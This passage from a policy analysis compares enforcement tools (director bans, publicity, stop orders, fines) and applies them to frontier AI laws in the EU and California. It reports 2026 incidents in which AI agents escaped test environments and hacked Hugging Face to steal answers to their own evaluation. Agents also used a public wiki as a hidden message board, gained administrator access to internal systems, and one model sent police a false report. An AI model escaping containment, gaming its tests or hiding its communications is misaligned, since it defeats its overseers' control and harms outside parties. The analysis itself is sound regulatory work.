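Only a ban on serving as a director outweighs the bonus. Bans are easier to impose than prison because the authority doesn't need a criminal trial. Under the British rules, a director can be banned if they ought to have known about the breach, but the Office of Fair Trading never obtained a ban on that basis. Its successor, the Competition and Markets Authority, secured the first in December 2016, a five-year ban on the managing director of an online poster seller, and has used bans regularly since.

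Stephan lists several weaknesses of a ban. It applies only to directors, so a director who failed to notice a cartel can be banned but the sales manager who ran it cannot. It means little to someone close to retirement, and a company can soften it with a generous severance package. The OFT's rules also protected current directors of any company that benefited from leniency from a ban, even if their company had confessed only after another member of the cartel.

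Personal liability should work best where one identifiable person commits a clearly defined act, such as falsifying a plant's discharge report or signing a false incident report about an AI model. "Inadequate mitigation" would be much harder to attribute to one person, because dozens of people may have contributed to the decision. Personal liability for a vague duty might mainly deter careful people from taking the job.

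### When colleagues find out

Managers can lose a great deal without being prosecuted. In *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) asked people with business experience to imagine being a manager who breaks environmental law. In one story the manager ignored an EPA order, and in the other the manager's plant released a toxic substance at levels far above its permit. Respondents rated how likely they were to do the same, and how likely and serious various consequences would be.

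A one-unit rise on the scale of formal consequences, such as arrest or a personal lawsuit, was associated with 43% lower odds of being willing to offend, and a one-unit rise on the scale of informal consequences with 51% lower odds. The informal scale covered losing the respect of business associates, losing one's job and harming one's job prospects, but not stigma from family and friends, which the discussion also mentions. Threats against the individual were more closely related to willingness to offend than threats against the company.

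Informal consequences deterred people less when they thought the violation would help their career, though the difference was borderline statistically significant. As those consequences went from fairly low to fairly high, the predicted probability of offending fell from 31% to 6% among people who saw no career benefit, but only from 47% to 30% among those who rated the benefit at five out of ten.

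The study can't establish that fear of colleagues caused the restraint. The researchers randomly varied many details of the stories, including whether the company had fired or reprimanded earlier offenders, but no detail about company discipline or compliance systems had a significant effect. The two scales that did matter measured respondents' own beliefs, and someone who finds pollution unthinkable will probably also expect colleagues to be appalled by it.

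The sample is also unusual. Of the 48 companies the researchers approached, three agreed to take part and one of those later withdrew. The other respondents came from a mailing that about 12% of recipients answered. The final analysis used 237 answers from 161 people. In 70% of those answers, the respondent reported no chance of offending.

*Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (Simpson, Garner and Gibbs, 2007), an earlier report from the same project, compared such a survey with companies' records. Managers said legal sanctions would influence them, but the records showed little sign that sanctions reduced reoffending. Regulators inspected and punished the worst companies most, which may hide some of the sanctions' effect, but the gap between the survey and the records is a reason to treat all the surveys in this section cautiously.

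### When customers and investors find out

Bad publicity should cost a company more than the fine if customers, suppliers or lenders become less willing to deal with it. Economists estimate this reputational loss by subtracting the expected fines, damages and clean-up costs from the fall in the company's market value when the news breaks.

Firms that pollute lose very little market value beyond the legal penalties they face. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that violators' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties. The sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with fines documented for 148, according to the investment firm Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the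 analysis and confirmed the result. In newer data, share prices fell less, and the average reputational loss was again too small to distinguish from zero.

Companies that mislead their own investors fare much worse. Jonathan Karpoff and other colleagues examined 585 cases of false financial reporting in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value when the news came out. At that rate, a company worth $1 billion would lose $380 million. About $93 million of the loss would correct for the inflated accounts, and $33 million would reflect expected legal penalties. The remaining $253 million, more than seven times the legal penalties, would come from damage to the company's reputation.

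The difference probably depends on who gets hurt. Investors who have been lied to will charge the company more for capital the next time it needs money. People who live downstream of a factory often buy nothing from it, so they have no business to withdraw. A frontier developer that leaked its corporate customers' data would probably lose many of them. If it skipped testing whether its model could help with biological weapons, the danger would fall mostly on people who aren't its customers, and its customers might not care enough to leave. Reputational damage is therefore least reliable as a substitute for fines in the cases that frontier AI laws mainly address.

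### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Publicity can still change conduct through people other than customers and investors. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers with serious safety violations. The agency sent them to local media and trade publications whenever the fine was at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*.

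That cutoff made a good natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine's size, which almost no other study in this field does. The comparison works only if officials didn't raise fines above the cutoff for employers they particularly wanted to name.

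After a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same industry complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much. The evidence suggests that employers feared their workers might respond to bad publicity in ways that cost the company money.

An agency would still need inspectors to get the effect behind the figure of 210, because each press release reported violations that OSHA had already established. Publicity increased the effect of those existing cases. It may also explain part of the effect that earlier studies credited to fines. For example, the paper mills that complied better after a neighbour was fined must have heard about the fine somehow.

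The effect may be weaker where unions have lost power and local newspapers have closed, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. Frontier developers have few unions, but technology journalists follow them closely, and they compete for a small number of researchers who can easily move to a rival. If those researchers care about safety, a public finding that their employer skipped a test could cost it more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Nobody has measured this, and some researchers may care more about pay or about working on the most capable models.

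### Why a stop order can cost more than the maximum fine

An authority can also order a company to stop processing personal data, close a plant or withdraw a product from the market. The AI Office can restrict or recall a model.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example, with an annual turnover of $30 billion, makes a quarter of its sales in the EU and keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales. If it has to leave the EU market, it loses $4.5 billion a year, or about $12.3 million a day. After 73 days, its losses equal the maximum fine of $900 million. If the order lasts until the developer completes a missing eight-week test, it loses about $690 million, not counting later losses from customers who switch to a competitor and stay there.

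An order to stop also costs a company money immediately, whereas the company can appeal a fine for years before paying it. The authority doesn't have to work out the right amount, because the cost grows until the company complies.

Italy's data protection authority used this power against OpenAI at the end of March 2023, ordering it to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, then restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. The order achieved more than the authority's December 2024 fine, which a court later annulled, and did so much sooner. But the changes were fairly cheap and did not settle whether the original training had been lawful.

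The same power worked less well against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In January 2025 DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block, but the threat of losing a market gives a company little reason to change its product if it does not value that market much.

### Why regulators hesitate

A stop order also hurts people who did nothing wrong. In 2013 India's Supreme Court found that a copper smelter in Tamil Nadu had polluted its surroundings for years, but let it stay open and ordered it to pay 1 billion rupees (about $18 million). The judges took into account the plant's jobs and its share of the country's copper production. Tamil Nadu closed the smelter in 2018, after police had killed 13 people during protests against it, and India went from being a net exporter of refined copper to a net importer.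 Withdrawing a widely used AI model would similarly disrupt hospitals, software companies and others that rely on it.

A mistaken ban is also harder to undo than a mistaken fine, because a court can refund the fine with interest but can't bring back customers who left during the ban. Regulators therefore want stronger proof before they stop a product, and may wait too long. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The regulator let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second one crashed in March 2019. Regulators around the world grounded the model only after the second crash. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crisis at $18.6 billion, about 76 times the $243.6 million criminal fine it later agreed to pay. Some of that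 cost would have arisen without the grounding, since airlines and passengers might have avoided the aircraft anyway.

If companies expect a regulator to hesitate, the threat loses most of its deterrent effect. For the developer in the example, a 1% chance of a year-long ban has an expected cost of $45 million, compared with $86 million for a 50% chance of a two-week suspension. The suspension would also harm users far less. Short orders with clear conditions for lifting them, like the Italian one, are therefore more believable than the threat of permanent removal.

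Orders to stop are effective only while the developer controls access to the model. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone with a copy can keep using them whatever the authority orders.

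## How AI developers have behaved under the first frontier laws

By early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a frontier developer under the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. The evidence so far consists of promises, filings, disputes over wording, official requests for information, and a large lawsuit under older laws. A handful of companies over about three years is too small a sample to measure the effect of penalty size, investigatory powers or rule content, but in most of these cases it is fairly clear which of the three was missing.

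### Promises with no penalty attached

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), based only on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure.

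The study measured disclosure, so a company could score zero and still have protected its weights. Companies have some reason not to describe their security in public, and nobody had the right to inspect it, so a company with excellent security and one with almost none could get the same score. The companies had also promised only to invest in safeguards, with no standard for how much protection was enough. A penalty alone would have achieved little without that standard and a right to inspect.

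In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework and promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May, and published the framework in August. In July it had also released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without the safety report that its competitors usually publish. The deadline was clear and the public could see that xAI had missed it, so the problem was not vague wording or a failure to detect the breach. Missing the deadline brought xAI only some bad publicity.

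Google's dispute was about which releases its commitment covered. It had committed to publish reports on significant new models, but it published the first safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. Google said the March release was experimental. A similar question, whether a duty applies before a model is officially released, became much more serious in 2026.

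### A year of European duties without fines

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines for breaking them. That year gives some idea of what a legal duty achieves without a penalty, although companies knew that penalties were coming.

Many large developers signed the EU's code of practice, and Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing required little of the signatories at first, and it gave them a recognised way to show compliance.

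Companies did worse on the duty to publish a summary of their training data. Many developers had provided only cursory information or none by August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, although the Commission had supplied a template and anyone can check whether a summary exists. British websites corrected their cookie banners after little more than a letter, but a detailed summary can cost an AI developer far more than the staff time needed to write it, because copyright holders may use it in a lawsuit. Some of the missing summaries were also not yet due, because older models have until August 2027 to comply.

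Officials also had trouble getting access to models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for months before the company agreed in June 2026. By then, the EU was only weeks away from being able to fine companies for refusing. The timing suggests that the approaching powers helped, but Anthropic may have had other reasons for agreeing when it did, such as wanting to finish its own security work first.

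The duty to report serious incidents had its first major test in July 2026. OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web reports that they did so to steal the answers to their own evaluation. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026).

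Both companies informed EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's report came after the post, or if the Commission received it and didn't tell Parliament.

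The Act requires a report "without undue delay". The code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Starting the count at discovery makes the deadline less demanding, because a developer that monitors its agents badly has longer to report what they do.

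### OpenAI's framework and the first allegation under SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first prominent allegation of a violation came the following month. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework called for extra safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving their developers or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, breaking both its framework and the law.

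OpenAI denied this. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, which it had found no sign of in its tests. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a critic who had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

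The two sides largely agreed on what had happened. OpenAI had published the risk rating itself, so nobody needed an inspection to discover it. They disagreed about the meaning of the framework OpenAI had written, and SB 53 doesn't say who should benefit when a framework is unclear. In a contract dispute, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. A company facing a civil penalty would argue that the term should be read in its favor.

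In the earlier formula, this kind of ambiguity brings v, the chance that a violator loses, closer to k, the chance that a complying company loses. Raising the maximum fine would have done little to clarify what the framework required. The small fine may still have mattered, because a low F can also reduce p. A case that depends on technical evidence about autonomy could take years, and the state could win at most $1 million for a single violation, so an attorney general with many other cases has limited reason to bring it.

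The Attorney General does not appear to have taken public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The allegation may still have influenced other developers by showing them that outsiders would compare their releases with their frameworks line by line. They could respond by following their frameworks more carefully or by promising less, although Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law already requires little more than a voluntary plan and honesty about it.

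### The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives this date and describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so it saw that approach directly.

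Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the office had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. News reports often give this number for the companies the office wrote to, but it covers only the copyright requests. The office had also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor use of their models after release. Virkkunen didn't say how many companies received these safety questions or name them.

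Not every major developer received a request in August. Virkkunen said the office was already in close contact with some of them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went mainly to companies that had no informal contact with the office. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal requests. Approaching companies this way was probably a sensible use of limited staff, and it gave them a reason to keep talking to the office, since those that did were less likely to receive a formal demand.

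| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's powers over general-purpose models take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson warns that it can restrict or recall models |
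| Mid-October | Virkkunen says that OpenAI and Anthropic have received requests about the summer's incidents |
| November | The Commission is seeking further details from both companies |
| Early December | The Commission is assessing their replies |

OpenAI and Anthropic had been cooperating informally with the AI Office, but it sent them formal requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. This is the best evidence so far that the office needed a legal power as well as voluntary cooperation.

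The power didn't produce complete answers quickly, even though the Commission has stronger powers over frontier AI than any other regulator. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what they had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

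The Commission also refused to say when OpenAI had filed its report about the Austrian wiki, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met its duty to report without undue delay. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before confirming it publicly on 5 September. If the report was equally late, it would be a fairly simple case under that duty. But OpenAI may have done exactly what the law requires if it filed the report promptly and in confidence.

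Staffing may become a problem as the work gets harder. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission's website, but they also work on research funding, innovation policy and other parts of the Act. The EU has been expanding the office and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the Commission doesn't have to rely only on its own specialists.

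An open letter from several European organisations, summarised by Uuk, argues that compliance with the most demanding duties is still judged by companies' own declarations. Lawyers can review 30 replies about copyright, but checking whether a developer's account of its containment system is true requires people who could build such a system, and most of them work for developers.

The AI Office has moved quickly by the standards of European technology regulation. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open before the end of December, about 15 weeks after the first requests, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Irish regulator spent more than four years on Meta's advertising terms. But the early steps of a case are the fastest, and a formal investigation would have to address a legal question that requests for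 information could leave open.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the resulting dispute over whether the Act applies. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly doesn't cover development and testing, and that calling an escaped agent a product in service stretches the law.

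A Commission official interpreted the exemption more narrowly, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and Bot Mutiny reports that the attack affected some of them.

The Next Web reports that one of the two models was OpenAI's flagship. If a version of it was already on sale in Europe, an exemption for work before release would be harder to use, which could help the Commission. However, California's lawyers describe the agents as running on experimental versions. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with the main training run and including the provider's later development of the model. This supports a broad reading, but the guidelines don't bind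 the Court of Justice.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, the AI Office could punish an accident but couldn't enforce the precautions that would have prevented it. On the official's reading, the Act becomes enforceable only after a model has escaped and caused an effect in the EU, so a developer that runs dangerous agents behind a weak barrier would break no duty as long as the barrier held.

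A recall has a similar limitation. When the spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls in September, the incidents under discussion had mostly happened in testing. Recalling a released model would cost OpenAI a great deal of money and might persuade it to change how it tests. But the recall would take the model away from European users, while the experiments that caused the problem could continue in California.

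The exemption also made sense when lawmakers wrote it. They wanted researchers to experiment without filing paperwork for every model, and an unreleased model seemed unlikely to hurt anyone outside the laboratory. That assumption is weaker now that agents can get onto the internet on their own. If the EU's courts accept Scannell's reading, larger fines and more inspectors won't help, because the rule doesn't cover the conduct.

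### What California's act leaves out during training

SB 53 exempts development only in part. A developer's framework has to cover the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The quarterly summaries for the Office of Emergency Services also concern internal use. But the act doesn't define internal use, so it is unclear whether the term includes using a model that is still being trained or tested.

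The rest of the act applies mainly when a developer releases a model or serious harm occurs. A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to others, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model still in training. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that breaks into a company's servers without injuring anyone therefore doesn't meet that definition.

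The act has a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, which doesn't require an injury. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether a hacking attempt to cheat on an evaluation qualifies. A developer could therefore have dozens of escapes in a year and conclude in good faith that it didn't have to report any of them.

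This is a gap in rule content, specifically coverage, so more precise wording wouldn't close it. Stronger inspection powers would help a little by letting officials find out what was happening, but they would still have no violation to prove.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the attack. At the end of September, he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). SB 53 gives the state no inspection powers, but the Attorney General has a general power to demand documents from companies suspected of breaking California law.

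California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's Attorney General accuses the company of falsely telling the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

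A legal nonprofit has brought a separate lawsuit over the same attack under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI has called that lawsuit completely without merit. No court has yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

The complaint's title page lists two legal bases, public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, but not SB 53. Under public nuisance law, a court can order a company to end something that endangers the community. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A claim under it can rest on violations of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still play a part in such a case.

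Several features of the laws may explain the choice. SB 53 penalises departures from a developer's published safety framework, which may not contain every internal policy that OpenAI is accused of breaking. Its duties concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The state also wants an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, and the act provides for civil penalties but not for such an order.

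The older laws may also be more expensive to break. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Counting 80 losses of control as 80 violations would limit the total to $200,000, but a court could instead count each misleading statement or each customer it reached. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a similar one on false advertising. The penalties were for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Public nuisance cases can also be expensive. In 2019, three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to end a California case over lead paint in homes.

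For this kind of accident, SB 53's $1 million cap may understate what a developer risks, because the larger threat comes from laws that don't specifically address AI. But nobody knows in advance what counts under those laws as an unfair way to test an AI model, so a developer could take considerable care and still lose. It could also take little care and win because the state can't show that the developer's public statements misled anyone.

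The investigation shows the limits of a power to demand documents. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. The Attorney General would have to go to court to force a fuller answer. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a company for an incomplete answer, but the Commission was also still asking basic questions in November, so California may lack more than a penalty for refusal.

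During an investigation, the state's subpoenas led OpenAI to disclose the figure of more than 80 losses of control, which is now public. The state might never have learned it under SB 53's reporting rules.

Private groups can't enforce SB 53 themselves, but four nonprofits have taken a similar route. In November, they asked a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The suit cites incidents at several companies, including a false report that an Anthropic model allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police. The Federal Trade Commission has also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny, so both companies now face investigations under consumer protection law as well as the AI Act.

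### Pauses that nobody ordered

Developers made some of their most expensive changes before any court or regulator required them. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

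SB 53's fine is unlikely to explain these pauses, because a pause could cost a developer far more than the $1 million penalty it would avoid. If a developer left 100,000 chips idle for 11 days, and each would cost $2 an hour to rent, the pause would cost about $53 million, before counting the delay to its next model. These figures are invented, and the company could reduce the loss by using some of the chips for other work.

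Fear of liability under other laws is more plausible. California was already investigating by the time of the second pause, and the AI Office could impose fines. A second attack like the one on Hugging Face would have made it much harder for OpenAI to call the first one unforeseeable. The state's account of the subpoenas is also consistent with a company worried about lawsuits. Documents about past incidents can help the other side in court, while a pause can only improve the company's record from then on.

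OpenAI also had its own reasons to improve containment. The state alleges that agents attacked the company's internal infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. A developer that can't keep its agents out of its own computers risks losing its research, its weights and its customers' data. If OpenAI was acting to protect itself, it would have made some of the changes even without a frontier AI law.

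Reputation should matter more here than it does for biological risk. Many of OpenAI's customers are businesses that could imagine themselves in Hugging Face's position and switch to a competitor. Investors may matter too. Anthropic is preparing to go public, and the nonprofits' complaint quotes its registration statement as warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company in that position has strong reasons to disclose bad news before someone else does.

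Some of the people involved were probably also frightened by what their models had done. The second pause followed a technical event and began more than a week before California served its September subpoena, as one would expect if safety staff had made or strongly influenced the decision. But concern about safety can't be the whole explanation. If the state is right, OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before the attack, when it had many of the same staff and the same stated principles.

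OpenAI's managers learned from the attack how badly containment could fail, and so did its customers, investors and regulators. The timing of the pauses therefore doesn't show whether the motive was concern about safety or fear of the consequences for the company. Internal messages might show this, if the California case gets far enough for the state to obtain them. A similar pause by a developer facing no lawsuit or investigation would also be better evidence of concern about safety than anything OpenAI has done since July.

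OpenAI has also asked for SB 53 to cover monitoring during training. This change would close part of the gap that its own agents exposed, and the request gives some support to the view that rule content was what the law lacked. OpenAI would also benefit. It has already paid for stricter monitoring, so a legal duty would mostly add costs for competitors that haven't, and supporting one may help it in court and with lawmakers who might otherwise demand more. The request could still be sincere, since a developer that wants to pause when its monitoring fails has good reason to want the same rule for its rivals. It loses less ground if they have to stop too.

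## Designing enforcement for frontier model obligations

If California extended SB 53 to cover monitoring during training, as OpenAI has asked, the state would still need a way to find out when a developer had switched its monitoring off, and a penalty large enough to deter developers from doing so. Data protection, antitrust and environmental enforcement offer some guidance on both, but frontier AI differs from all three fields.

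### What carries over from other fields

Gujarat's pollution board had about 20,000 plants to supervise, but there are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could assign a permanent team to each one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar by stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. With a staff of 160, the minimum that Pour Demain recommended for the EU, a regulator could assign twenty people to each of eight developers. Inspectors who spend years at one company may adopt its point of view, so they would have to rotate.

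AI developers' safety duties change faster than duties in the other fields. A wastewater permit can keep the same limit for years, and plants learn from experience what their regulator tolerates. A test of whether a model gives dangerous help with biology may be out of date before the first dispute about it reaches a court. The evidence that clear duties work therefore applies well to deadlines and publication requirements, but less well to technical safeguards.

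Many breaches would also happen inside private systems, where outside checks like those on British cookie banners can't detect them. The Gujarat audit experiment is a closer match, because auditors there reported facts that few outsiders could see. Its result depended heavily on who chose and paid the auditor, and there is no obvious reason this would matter less at an AI company.

The worst harms are rare, so a developer could skip its safeguards for ten years without causing a catastrophe, whereas a leak at a plant shows up in monthly readings. The authority therefore has to penalise developers for skipping precautions, especially since no developer could pay for a catastrophe afterwards. It also can't judge its enforcement by counting catastrophes, and would have to look at lesser failures, such as how often agents escape from test environments.

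### Matching the levers to four duties

Anyone can check online whether a developer has published a safety framework. If it hasn't, a modest daily fine should usually be enough, because the developer can stop the fine by publishing one. A framework that has every heading but almost no commitments is a harder problem. The main frontier AI bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the bill with Democrat Lori Trahan. It went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

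Victims sometimes reveal an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. An incident that harms nobody outside the company may surface only through an employee or an audit of the company's logs. To prove that a report was late, the authority needs to know when the developer learned enough to have to report and when it did so. SB 53's main weakness here is that it covers too few incidents. The FRONTIER Act would count stolen weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is injured. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer whose agents had escaped from 80 tests might report 80 incidents or none.

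A developer that breaks its own safety framework usually does so where outsiders can't see it, for instance by cutting a promised eight-week test to three weeks. Audits, employees and demands for documents can reveal the breach. The authority then compares the test records with the framework, which is easy only if the records exist and the framework is clear. Lawmakers could help by having courts treat a missing record as a failed test and interpret an ambiguous promise against the developer. The penalty has to exceed what the developer saved through the breach, which may be $100 million or more.

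Keeping risk below a threshold is the hardest duty to enforce. The FRONTIER Act would have outside verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion of benefits but might cause $1 trillion of damage. If the chance of that damage is one in a thousand, the expected damage is $1 billion and the model passes. At one in a hundred, it is $10 billion and the model fails. Two competent verifiers could easily differ by that much, so v and k would be close together and a large fine would fall on unlucky developers almost as often as careless ones. An order to add a specific safeguard, backed by a fine for disobeying it, suits this duty better.

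| Duty | How a breach comes to light | What proves it | Penalty that fits | Lever to strengthen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Anyone can check the website | The missing or incomplete document | Modest daily fine | Rule content, to prevent empty frameworks |
| Report an incident | Victims, employees, audits of logs | The dates of discovery and reporting | Daily fine well above the penalty for what the report reveals | Rule content, to cover incidents without injuries; then detection |
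| Follow one's own framework | Audits, employees, document demands | Test records compared with the promise | Several times the cost saved, or a share of turnover | Investigatory powers, then penalty size |
| Keep risk below a threshold | Independent testing | Expert judgement, until a measurable limit exists | Order to add safeguards or suspend use, with a fine for defiance | Rule content and technical capacity together |

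### Fixed fines, turnover and gain

A fixed fine is simple and predictable, but the same amount can ruin one company and barely affect another. Charging it daily partly solves this problem. The FRONTIER Act treats each day of noncompliance as a separate violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million a day. This also settles how to count violations, which SB 53 leaves open.

The table below uses the earlier example of the developer with a turnover of $30 billion, which now skips a $100 million safeguard for 180 days. As before, the duty is clear and the chance of a successful investigation is 0.3, so the incentive to comply is 24% of the fine. The calculation assumes a single continuing violation and the maximum fine.

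| How the law sets the fine | Fine | Incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, counted once | $1 million | $240,000 |
| $250,000 a day | $45 million | $10.8 million |
| $1 million a day | $180 million | $43.2 million |
| Five times the cost saved | $500 million | $120 million |
| 3% of turnover | $900 million | $216 million |

Only the last two would make the developer install the safeguard. At $1 million a day, the breach would have to last more than a year before the penalties exceeded what the developer saved.

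When fines are scaled to turnover, the maximum depends on the size of the company, not the seriousness of the violation. It is the same for a late form as for a missing safeguard, so the authority has to choose a proportionate fine in each case and defend it in court. Turnover also understates the resources of a developer that has raised billions and sold almost nothing. The maximum fine for such a company under the AI Act is €15 million. The FRONTIER Act defines large developers partly by their spending on AI, and lawmakers could scale fines to that spending as well.

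A fine set as a multiple of the developer's gain from breaking the rule follows the incentive most directly. With the figures above, the fine has to be at least 4.2 times the gain under a clear duty and about 17 times under the earlier vague duty. The US Environmental Protection Agency already estimates what polluters save by delaying or avoiding compliance costs, and tries to recover at least that much. For AI, the largest gain may be an earlier launch, which is hard to value. If skipping the safeguard also brought in $200 million of extra profit and the authority overlooked it, a fine of five times the $100 million it did count would be too small.

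Lawmakers could base the fine on the developer's gain from the violation and cap it at a share of turnover. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic proposed fines in its June 2026 policy framework that are tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations.

### Fines for refusing information

The penalty for refusing to hand over a document should be at least as high as the penalty for the suspected violation. Otherwise, a developer will withhold documents that would prove the violation. The AI Act meets this test by applying the same 3% ceiling to both penalties.

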